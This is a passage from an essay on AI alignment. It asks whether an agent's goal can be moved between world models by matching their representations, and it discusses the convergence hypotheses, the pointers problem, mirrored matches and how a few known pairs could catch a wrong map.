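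The gap should narrow as agents improve, because the error shrinks as goals get deeper, but it shrinks slowly. To guarantee that the error on the one-in-a-thousand event is at most a tenth of its probability, at the same failure rate, the formula requires goals about 220,000 steps deep. An agent may know about rare events long before it is competent enough for the guarantee to apply.

A better reply relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis. People mostly care about ordinary objects and other people, and under the hypothesis different minds should share these concepts. A designer could then state the goal in those terms and ignore the detail on which models disagree. This would work for goals such as keeping a robot away from people. It is less convincing for the values that Wentworth himself discusses, which depend on what is happening inside things that look the same, such as whether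 a smile is genuine.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained models share a geometry but reject the Platonic explanation that it comes from the world itself. The shared structure might instead come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth under which people generated all the data.

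*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper that draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, also accepts the evidence of convergence. It points out that the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis compares only relations between representations and doesn't require an ideal reality behind them. It describes categories as useful compressions tied together by overlapping resemblances, and argues that models converge on the way people use them. Because that use changes, the shared geometry reflects it only at one point in time. The paper doesn't discuss moving goals, but its view implies that a goal matched to today's concepts could refer to something slightly different in a model trained on later data.

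Other critics of universality make the same point. People took the photographs and wrote the text with instruments and categories that suited them, so more data of this kind only extends the human record. A model trained only on simulations of quantum systems or protein folding might settle on concepts with no everyday counterpart. These critics question even the gas example, because physics doesn't determine how to group the gas's microscopic states into larger ones, and different groupings could give different "natural" variables.

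This doesn't undermine a match between two models trained on human data, whose concepts may well agree because they share that data. But it weakens any promise that later systems will match too. If models converge today because of shared training data, a change in the data could end the convergence, whereas convergence on the structure of the world would continue.

### One picture of the world, different aims

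Two chess programs can have identical knowledge of the board but opposite goals. A perfect match between their world models would pair "white has won" in one program with "white has won" in the other, and likewise for "black has won", but it would not show which outcome is each program's goal.

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives an agent's behaviour from its environment and goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and behaviour. Their theorem recovers the environment from the behaviour and goals. In each case, two of the three determine the third, at least approximately, so a model of the environment alone is not enough to determine a goal.

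In chess, this problem can also combine with symmetry. Swapping the two colours and turning the board upside down preserves every rule except that white moves first, which affects how common different positions and results are. A program that matched board positions by their structure might therefore pair the two colours wrongly, so that an agent told to win as white would try to win as black.

The problem is harder for systems that model people. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that a simulation of every molecule in some humans would contain their values, but someone would still have to point to them. A language model that predicts people well may represent what a person wants, what they say they want and what they would approve of. These often coincide, so training on human feedback may pick out the wrong one.

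*The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when they notice mass graves in the news pictures, and the system concludes that the person objects to news coverage of mass killing. A match could carry this mistaken goal to a second model with perfect accuracy.

If a designer has already written a reward function in model A's terms, the correspondence only has to carry that function over, and nobody needs to search model B for a goal. This works cleanly in systems like LeWorldModel, where the goal is a single point and the planner will pursue any other point just as readily. If nobody wrote the goal down, inverse reinforcement learning might recover it from behaviour, though Richens and colleagues note that this fully determines the reward only if one knows the best behaviour in several different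 environments.

The reply is much weaker for a system whose aims came from training. An engineer would first have to find the goal, because it isn't stored in a separate part of the network that could be copied. Installing it in the new system is another problem, because a model can represent a goal without pursuing it, as a chess program represents its opponent's aim of winning.

### A wrong match that looks right

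Structure-only matching has no independent evidence to test its answer against. If a wrong map fits as well as the right one, as with the mirrored faces, the program's score cannot reveal the mistake. A reversed map is also harder to notice than a noisy one, because the agent still acts competently while pursuing the wrong goal.

Wentworth has a similar worry about alignment by default. He thinks a system successfully aligned this way could safely help design its successor, because it would have a basically correct model of human values. But he writes that nobody could tell for sure whether the alignment had worked.

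A small amount of paired data would help a great deal here. Suppose a designer had five known pairs and accepted a map only if it got at least three of them right. At the success rates in the face experiments, a correct map would fail this test about 0.2% of the time, and a mirrored map would pass it about 1% of the time. Without such pairs, Yin and colleagues' agreement score offers some protection.

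Five pairs can reveal that the whole space is reversed, but they would almost certainly miss rare errors like those in the planner example. If one state in 10,000 is bad, a designer would need about 30,000 random pairs to have a 95% chance of including a bad one.

Checking the states that the planner actually chooses would take far fewer pairs. In the example, the winning state's true reward is −0.255, but the translated goal gave it +0.255, so measuring the true reward of that one state would expose the problem. This requires a way to judge a state in the new model by the designer's original intention. The game's score provides one for a car on a simulated track, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for a goal such as the happiness of people whom the designer will never meet.
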